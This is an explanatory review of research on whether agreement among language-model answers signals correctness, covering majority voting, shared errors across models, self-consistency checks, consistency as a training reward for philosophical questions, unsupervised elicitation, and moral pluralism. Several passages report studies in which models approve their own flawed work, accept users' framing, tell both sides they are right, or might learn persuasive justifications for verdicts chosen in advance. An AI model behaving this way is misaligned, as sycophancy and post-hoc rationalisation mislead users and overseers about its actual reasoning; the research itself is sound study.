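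Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common choice had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. The sample is too small to determine the size of the drop. But a single shuffled version could reveal a preference for certain positions that asking the original question 50 times could not.

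Agreement was more useful for saving effort. Stopping once the answers had clearly converged took an average of 20 answers instead of 50, with the same error rate.

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on two Qwen3 models in which it can be switched on or off. Each model answered every problem in five tests eight times. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. On the science questions, for example, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without it.

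Voting can't easily remove errors that are so alike. However, reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On a standard mathematics test, going from one answer to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Althoubi also tried weighting answers by signs of confidence, such as token probabilities or the length of the reasoning. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases.

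### Votes across different models

Models trained by different companies may make more varied mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared two ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. One took the most common answer, and the other took the answer favoured by a panel of four different models, each of which had solved the problem once. On 30 AIME problems, the panel chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the most common answer was correct 36.7% of the time. The panel's score was the highest possible for choosing among the 12 solutions, because none of them was correct for the remaining problems. On science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

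The difference between the two subjects is what the spread of errors would predict. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be almost any number, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong. If each mistaken model has a chance s of choosing the same tempting answer, then

P(all M agree on one wrong answer) = P(all M are wrong) × sᴹ

The whole panel gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of the science questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options. Comparing the panel's answers could not reveal these errors.

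Ding also found signs of shared mistakes between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14 of the same science questions wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. Chance alone would have produced about five matches.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked by legal experts and students. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, although with 15 models and four options, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

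Majority voting would help someone who had to choose one of the 15 models blindly, because the models' average accuracy was about 75% and the vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote lost to the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave the weakest model, with an accuracy of 57.7%, as much weight as the strongest.

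### When to override the majority

When the majority answer is wrong, the other answers may all be wrong too. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models answer 150 competition problems 16 times each. The majority vote was correct 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

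The researchers then obtained eight further answers, and replaced the majority's answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) / number of cases

The source of the new answers made a large difference. When the same model reasoned again, it almost never overturned its earlier vote. When it wrote programs and the researchers ran them, requiring six of the eight results to agree corrected 2.59 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. Requiring only five to agree corrected slightly more (2.81) but made 0.67 correct answers per 100 cases wrong.

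Adding a more accurate model corrected up to 9 answers per 100 cases. But the combination never clearly beat the more accurate model alone, even when that model's answer was chosen by a vote among just its own eight answers. Programs may have helped because running one produces a result the model hasn't already worked out, although Ma and Zhang did not isolate that cause.

When the correct answer is outvoted, comparing arguments can work better than counting answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the points where written solutions diverge and ask a model which next step is better supported. This improved on majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average in systems built from small models. When only a minority of solutions had the correct answer, the method recovered it in 65% of cases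 on one mathematics test and 82% on another. The researchers trained the comparison model on problems with known answers, so the method may work less well where such training isn't possible.

### Consistent models and repeated clinical mistakes

Some systems ask a model to check its own work and treat its approval as a second opinion. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how well ten models agree with themselves when they do this. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. The tests covered 491 concepts and did not require knowing whether the original output was right.

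Mancoridis and Hitzig then looked at how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, the more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. On a consistency scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), a score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because consistency makes a model easier to use in an automated system but was associated with more errors here.

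The link between consistency and mistakes appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not significantly more prone to mistakes (the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147). The evidence is therefore limited to differences between ten models, which also differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

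Some of the measured consistency may also come from a tendency to approve everything, since a model that approves whatever it reads will usually approve its own work. Much of the association depended on a single test, in which the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation. This resembles a common failure in the medical cases, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a safety warning. A model that approves its own incomplete explanations is a poor safeguard against such omissions.

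### What makes agreement worth trusting

The voters first have to be good enough. On the kind of question being asked, the right answer must be more common than any single wrong one, or voting will make the result worse. A developer can check this on similar questions with known answers, where they can also compare the vote with the best single model. (Where no such questions exist, the check is impossible, a difficulty that the next section takes up.)

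The answers' mistakes should also have different causes. Repeated answers from one model can differ by chance, so voting removes mistakes that occur in only some of them. Shuffling the options or redrawing the charts also removes errors caused by how the question is presented. Using different models may remove some errors from one company's training, but not a misconception that appears in everyone's training data.

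Even voters who reason in completely different ways will all be wrong if they rely on the same false information. Suppose four engineers predict when a bridge will open, using one inspection report that has a 20% chance of being misleading. If a misleading report leads all four to the wrong answer, their vote can't be right more than 80% of the time. A second inspection can raise that limit, but a fifth engineer reading the same report can't. Similarly, having a language model answer a question 50 times adds no new evidence unless it runs a calculation or consults another source along the way.

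### When disagreement should lead to action

A divided vote is useful information if the voters are independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the vote, the chance that the majority will be right is 93.8%. If the vote then turns out to be 8–6, the chance falls to 84.5%. When both answers are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

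odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))ᵐ

where m is the margin, the number of votes for the majority minus the number against. An 8–6 vote has a margin of two, so it is exactly as convincing as two advisers who agree.

Some disagreement is normal even among good advisers. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. Whether to act on a divided vote therefore depends on the margin and on how serious a mistake would be.

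Suppose a council is deciding whether to book an opening ceremony for a bridge that is equally likely to be on time or late. Booking gains £10,000 if the bridge is on time and loses £30,000 if it is late, and not booking gains nothing. The council can also pay £4,000 for an inspection that will show whether the bridge will be on time, and then book only if it will. It has three independent advisers, who are each right 70% of the time. The table shows the average result of each choice.

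| Advisers who predict "on time" | Chance of being on time | Book now | Inspect first | Don't book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 92.7% | +£7,081 | +£5,270 | £0 |
| 2 of 3 | 70.0% | −£2,000 | +£3,000 | £0 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | −£18,000 | −£1,000 | £0 |
| 0 of 3 | 7.3% | −£27,081 | −£3,270 | £0 |

The council should book if all three predict that the bridge will be on time, pay for the inspection if two do, and otherwise not book. This policy earns £2,255 on average, compared with £1,000 for always inspecting and £680 for always following the majority. If no inspection is available, the council should put off booking after a 2–1 vote in favour, because booking is worthwhile only when the bridge has a more than 75% chance of being on time.

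Now suppose all three advisers rely on the same report and always give the same answer. They are still right 70% of the time, but a unanimous "on time" now means a 70% chance instead of 92.7%. If the council treats the advisers as independent, it will book immediately, expecting to gain £7,081 on average, but it will actually lose £2,000 on average. It should have paid for the inspection, but the advisers' agreement made that seem unnecessary.

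Passing a difficult question to another model helps only if that model is more likely to get it right. Ding simulated a system that passed questions from cheaper GPT-4.1 models to more expensive ones when the answers disagreed. At best, the system answered 36% of the science questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly. The system sent its hardest questions to GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed with each other more often than mini's but were no more accurate.

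## Can consistency guide answers that nobody can check?

A council can learn how reliable its advisers are by comparing their past predictions with what happened. It can't do that for questions such as whether insects are conscious, because nobody knows the answer to any of them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions *conceptual*. These questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions, including moral ones, are conceptual.

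Developers need something to reward when they train a model, and people disagree about whether insects are conscious. But almost everyone would agree that a model shouldn't say 70% to one wording of the question and 40% to another, and that bees and ants can't both be conscious with a higher probability than bees alone. Oesterheld, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that consistency might therefore work as a reward where correctness can't. It would also be cheap, because language models can write the paraphrases and a program can compare the probabilities. (If one model writes, answers and checks the questions, though, its errors may be correlated.)

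Training models to be consistent could make them less sycophantic and less sensitive to wording, which would be useful in itself. A more ambitious hope is that models would have to think more carefully to become consistent, and so would get better at philosophy in general.

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

Testing the ambitious hope requires measuring how good a model is at philosophy. Cooper and colleagues do this by judging arguments instead of conclusions. For example, utilitarianism is the theory that we should produce as much total wellbeing as possible. It is hard to say whether the theory is true, but if its defender was discussing only finite amounts of wellbeing, it is easier to say that an objection about infinite amounts misses the point.

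Their dataset, LMCA, contains short position texts and critiques of them, which experts rated from 0 to 1. One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique 0 to 0.05 overall, because the premise is only a claim about what someone believes. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95 to 1 overall. The model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength, while the experts gave it 0 to 0.1.

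A model's error depends on how it ranks critiques of the same position. The error for a pair of critiques is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, which is almost a full point for the two critiques above. The error for the whole dataset is an average of the errors for these pairs.

"Error" here means disagreement with a few experts, one of whom, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything. The experts agree with each other much more than they agree with models. But a model can score well for superficial reasons. For example, the team's own long critiques are almost always strong, so a judge that simply preferred long critiques would often be right.

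### Are steadier judges better judges?

Oesterheld used models to reword 398 critiques slightly and approved each new version by hand. Each judge, meaning a model with a particular prompt, then rated every original and every rewording 20 to 40 times. If x and y are the judge's average ratings of the two versions, the inconsistency score is

average over pairs of [ (x − y)² − (Var(X) + Var(Y)) / n ] / variance of the judge's ratings across the dataset

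where Var(X) and Var(Y) measure how much the ratings of each version vary from one run to the next, and n is the number of runs.

The subtraction corrects for chance. Suppose a judge rates each version 20 times, and its ratings of any one critique have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the wording has no effect, the two averages will still differ slightly, and the squared difference will be 0.004 on average. The correction is (0.04 + 0.04) / 20, which is also 0.004, so this judge's score will be zero on average.

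Dividing by the variance of a judge's ratings corrects for judges that give everything nearly the same rating and so can't be very inconsistent. If rewording moves a judge's average rating by 0.1, the squared difference is 0.01. After the division, the score is 0.11 for a judge whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the dataset, and 1 for a judge with a standard deviation of 0.1. Oesterheld points out that this creates a new loophole, because a judge can lower its inconsistency score by giving more extreme ratings.

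The table shows how inconsistency correlated with error. A positive number means that more consistent judges tended to have less error. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated.

| Judges | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, one outlier removed | 0.38 (p = 0.030) | 0.36 (p = 0.042) |
| The same models with the outlier | 0.19 (p = 0.30) | 0.35 (p = 0.046) |
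| GPT-5 Nano with 116 different settings | 0.24 (p = 0.0095) | 0.28 (p = 0.0024) |
| Haiku 3 with 105 different settings | 0.03 (p = 0.78) | 0.13 (p = 0.19) |

The outlier was a small Qwen3 model, about ten times as inconsistent as the next-worst model. Differences in capability may explain the correlation across the 32 models, as in the forecasting studies. A reader who was studying consistency on other questions made this point in reply to the post. But one of the most consistent models was GPT-4.1 Nano, which is small and cheap.

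The results for GPT-5 Nano are more relevant to training, because the model stays the same and only its instructions, examples and temperature vary. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 means that the more consistent of two settings is also the better judge about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true relationship may be stronger, because each setting's scores were so noisy that nearly all their margins of error overlapped. The result for Haiku 3, an older model, doesn't contradict this one, since a true correlation of about 0.15 could easily have produced both. Oesterheld can't collect more data on Haiku 3, because Anthropic has retired it.

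These correlations are evidence that consistency and good judgement are related in some models, but they don't show that improving one improves the other. Good instructions might independently make a model steadier and more accurate. So might a preference for long critiques, since slight rewording barely changes a critique's length. Training would also optimize the score much harder than choosing among 116 random settings does, so it would be more likely to find loopholes such as extreme ratings. ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts obey chosen rules but did not reliably make them more accurate.

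Oesterheld described this as a small preliminary experiment and planned a full paper. The same team has since built ACCoRD, a benchmark of consistency on conceptual questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a wider index of reasoning ability. Models wrote nearly 14,000 consistency rules for ACCoRD, but only the 567 that the team approved count towards the index. The team uses inconsistency mainly as a warning. If a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default. This is much safer than training for consistency, because it doesn't assume that a consistent model is right.

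A model can rate consistently and still judge poorly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B on the LMCA dataset. Even before training, the model gave reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. Yet in one test, of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, it rated 29% at 0.9 or higher. After fine-tuning on a few hundred expert ratings, it rated none of them that high, and its ranking error fell in all five divisions of the data. Rewarding the original model for agreement between paraphrases would have had almost no inconsistency to correct, although its judgement had plenty of room to improve.

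### Searching for truth without labels

Other researchers have tried to use consistency to find out what a model already knows. *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting accurate answers from a model without giving it answers that people have marked as right or wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the main methods and test their limits in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

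Burns and colleagues introduced one of these methods, Contrast-Consistent Search, in 2022. It takes a question, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and records the model's activations for each. It then trains a probe to turn these activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives p to the "yes" version and q to the "no" version, training minimises

[p − (1 − q)]² + min(p, q)²

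The first term enforces the negation rule, and the second penalises uncertain answers. A probe that always gives 50% satisfies the first term but scores 0.25 on the second, while one that gives 90% for a statement and 10% for its negation scores only 0.01 in total. Burns and colleagues' probes were more accurate than the models' direct answers across ten datasets.

However, a probe that outputs 10% and 90% also scores 0.01, so the method can separate statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Someone has to determine that by other means.

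In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues raised the deeper objection that many properties besides truth hold for exactly one of a statement and its negation. For example, if the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the bridge will be late, then "Alice agrees with this" is true of "the bridge will be late" and false of "the bridge will be on time". A probe that detects Alice's opinion can therefore get a perfect score, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that probes do sometimes learn a character's opinion instead of the truth.

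A newer method, internal coherence maximisation (Wen and colleagues, 2025), works with labels instead of activations. It searches for true-or-false labels for a collection of statements. The labels must be logically consistent, and the model must be able to predict each one from the others. For small training sets, fine-tuning a model on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning it on the correct ones.

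*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers taken together, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial probabilities closely match the process that produced the data. Such a match is plausible for school mathematics, where much of the training text is correct, but the most coherent set of answers about insect consciousness may reflect only a common human outlook.

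Canavan and colleagues tested several methods under three conditions that are likely in practice:

- *Something is more noticeable than the truth.* In one dataset, each statement by a politician or other public figure was true or false and also had a political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.
- *Nearly all the examples have the same label.* A collection of computer commands might be 99% safe, while Contrast-Consistent Search assumes a roughly even split.
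- *Some questions have no clear answer.* The researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several probes, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, only partly helped. The tests did not include internal coherence maximisation itself, but they did include a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. The first and third conditions matter most for philosophy, where opinions are often easier to detect than truth and some questions may have no determinate answer.

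### Models that train on their own texts

One source of inconsistency is that a model learns from many authors. Even if each author is consistent, the majority view may not be. Suppose three authors rank three objects by size:

| Author | Ranking, smallest first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Two of the three say that A is smaller than B, two say that B is smaller than C, and two say that C is smaller than A. A model that adopted the majority view on each pair would contradict itself.

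Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), studied this with small models trained from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only stated which of two objects, out of 200, came first in an order. The models' beliefs were inconsistent even after training on consistent texts. The researchers then had each model write texts that expressed its own beliefs and train on them, and the beliefs gradually became more coherent. *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary by Betz's group DebateLab@KIT, reports that this self-training greatly reduced inconsistencies but did not remove all of them. It compares the process to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosophical practice of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

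Betz and Richardson also gave the models new evidence. Models that continued to train on their own texts adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, while models that stopped had trouble keeping their beliefs coherent. Training for consistency helped these models update, probably because they worked out what the new fact implied rather than learning to repeat an old answer.

This process can't identify the right ranking, though. In the example above, a model can remove the contradiction by dropping any one of the three majority views, and each choice leaves a different consistent ranking. These models were also tiny by current standards, and their language had only a few rules. Moral and philosophical claims rarely have such clear implications.

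### Firmer moral verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, provide a more direct warning about moral questions. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. The reward was for the quality of the argument, not for consistency, but the model became more consistent anyway. These are the results on other tests:

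| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the correct moral of a fable (out of five) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options mattered less than half as much, but the model's judgement did not improve and may have become slightly worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest route, accepting whatever premises the user provides. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had a similar effect. Changes of verdict fell to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

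The second row is also a consistency check, because it compares verdicts on one conflict from two points of view. A tester who used it would have noticed that the model still told both parties they were right. The experiment shows that one kind of consistency can improve without the others, but it doesn't show that a model could pass many different checks and still have poor moral judgement. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, though all three versions produced the same pattern.

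### Do moral truths fit together?

The hope that consistency can guide answers nobody can check assumes that true answers form a system. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has similarly said that "all the true things are connected in the world". Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, agrees that this holds for subjects such as geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague must be east of Paris, so a model that has learned one fact can infer the other. A contradiction between its answers shows that at least one of them is wrong.

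Queloz doubts that moral truths work this way. He draws on *value pluralism*, the view that there are many distinct values, such as honesty and kindness, which can conflict and have no common scale for comparing them. Suppose a friend asks whether you like a painting they have spent a year on, and you don't. You ought to tell the truth because honesty matters, and you ought to spare their feelings because kindness matters. If two beliefs about geography conflicted like this, one of them would have to be false, but pluralists think both of these moral beliefs can be true. Whichever you choose, you may reasonably regret what you gave up, because the other value still counted.

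If this is right, a model can't fill gaps in its moral knowledge by looking for the answer that best fits what it already knows. A developer who removes conflicting moral claims from the training data to make it consistent would also remove part of the truth. Queloz concludes that the person who has to act must judge which value matters more in the situation, and that no model can make that judgement for them.

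The best reply is that conflicting values need not produce conflicting answers. "Honesty is a reason to tell your friend" and "kindness is a reason not to" are compatible, so a model's answer can include both. Pluralism is also no reason for the balance between them to change when the question is reworded. A model that recommends honesty in one wording and tact in another is responding to an irrelevant difference in wording rather than to a deep conflict between values.

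This reply works for the simplest checks, but not for the more ambitious use of consistency. If values have no common scale, a verdict about the painting may reveal little about what to say to a friend who has written a bad novel, so a developer can't use one answer to correct the other. Penalising disagreement also causes a problem when neither option is better and the two aren't exactly equal. A model that recommends each option half the time has made no mistake about their value, but the penalty would push it to favour one. The developer could avoid this by rewarding the model for saying, under every wording, that reasonable people could choose either.

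### When should moral answers differ?

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, go further and argue that inconsistency is sometimes desirable. They distinguish six meanings of moral consistency and argue that each has justified exceptions. They think a model should normally be consistent but may depart from this when it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and states it openly. They criticise benchmarks that treat moral consistency as always good. Itamar Pres, a co-author of the paper, also proposed with Li that models be rewarded for consistency, so the two positions are evidently meant to be compatible.

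Suppose a model tells one user to keep a promise to visit a friend, and tells another, whose child is ill, to break a similar promise. A test that paired these questions because both concern promises would count the answers as inconsistent. A defender of consistency can reply that the test shouldn't have paired them. The child's illness is a relevant difference, so the questions aren't equivalent, just as forecasts made before and after an inspector's report needn't match. On this view, most justified inconsistencies are correct answers to different questions, and a model should still give true paraphrases the same answer.

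That is a good reply for paraphrases, but it makes the original hope harder to fulfil for other questions. Someone has to decide which differences between questions matter, and people disagree about this too. For example, some people think "Is it wrong to eat a dog?" and "Is it wrong to eat a pig?" must have the same answer because the animals can suffer equally. Others think our relationship with dogs makes a difference. A developer who requires the same answer to both takes a side in the moral dispute that consistency was supposed to avoid. VAL-Bench avoids much of this difficulty because its paired prompts take opposite sides of one controversy, but few moral questions come in such pairs.

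Asking the model to explain its exceptions helps only if the reasons it gives are the ones that determine its verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their training method could produce persuasive justifications for a verdict chosen in advance. A tester can look for this by changing one detail at a time. If the model says that the child's illness justifies breaking the promise, its advice should change when the illness is removed, but not when the only change is what the user hopes to hear.
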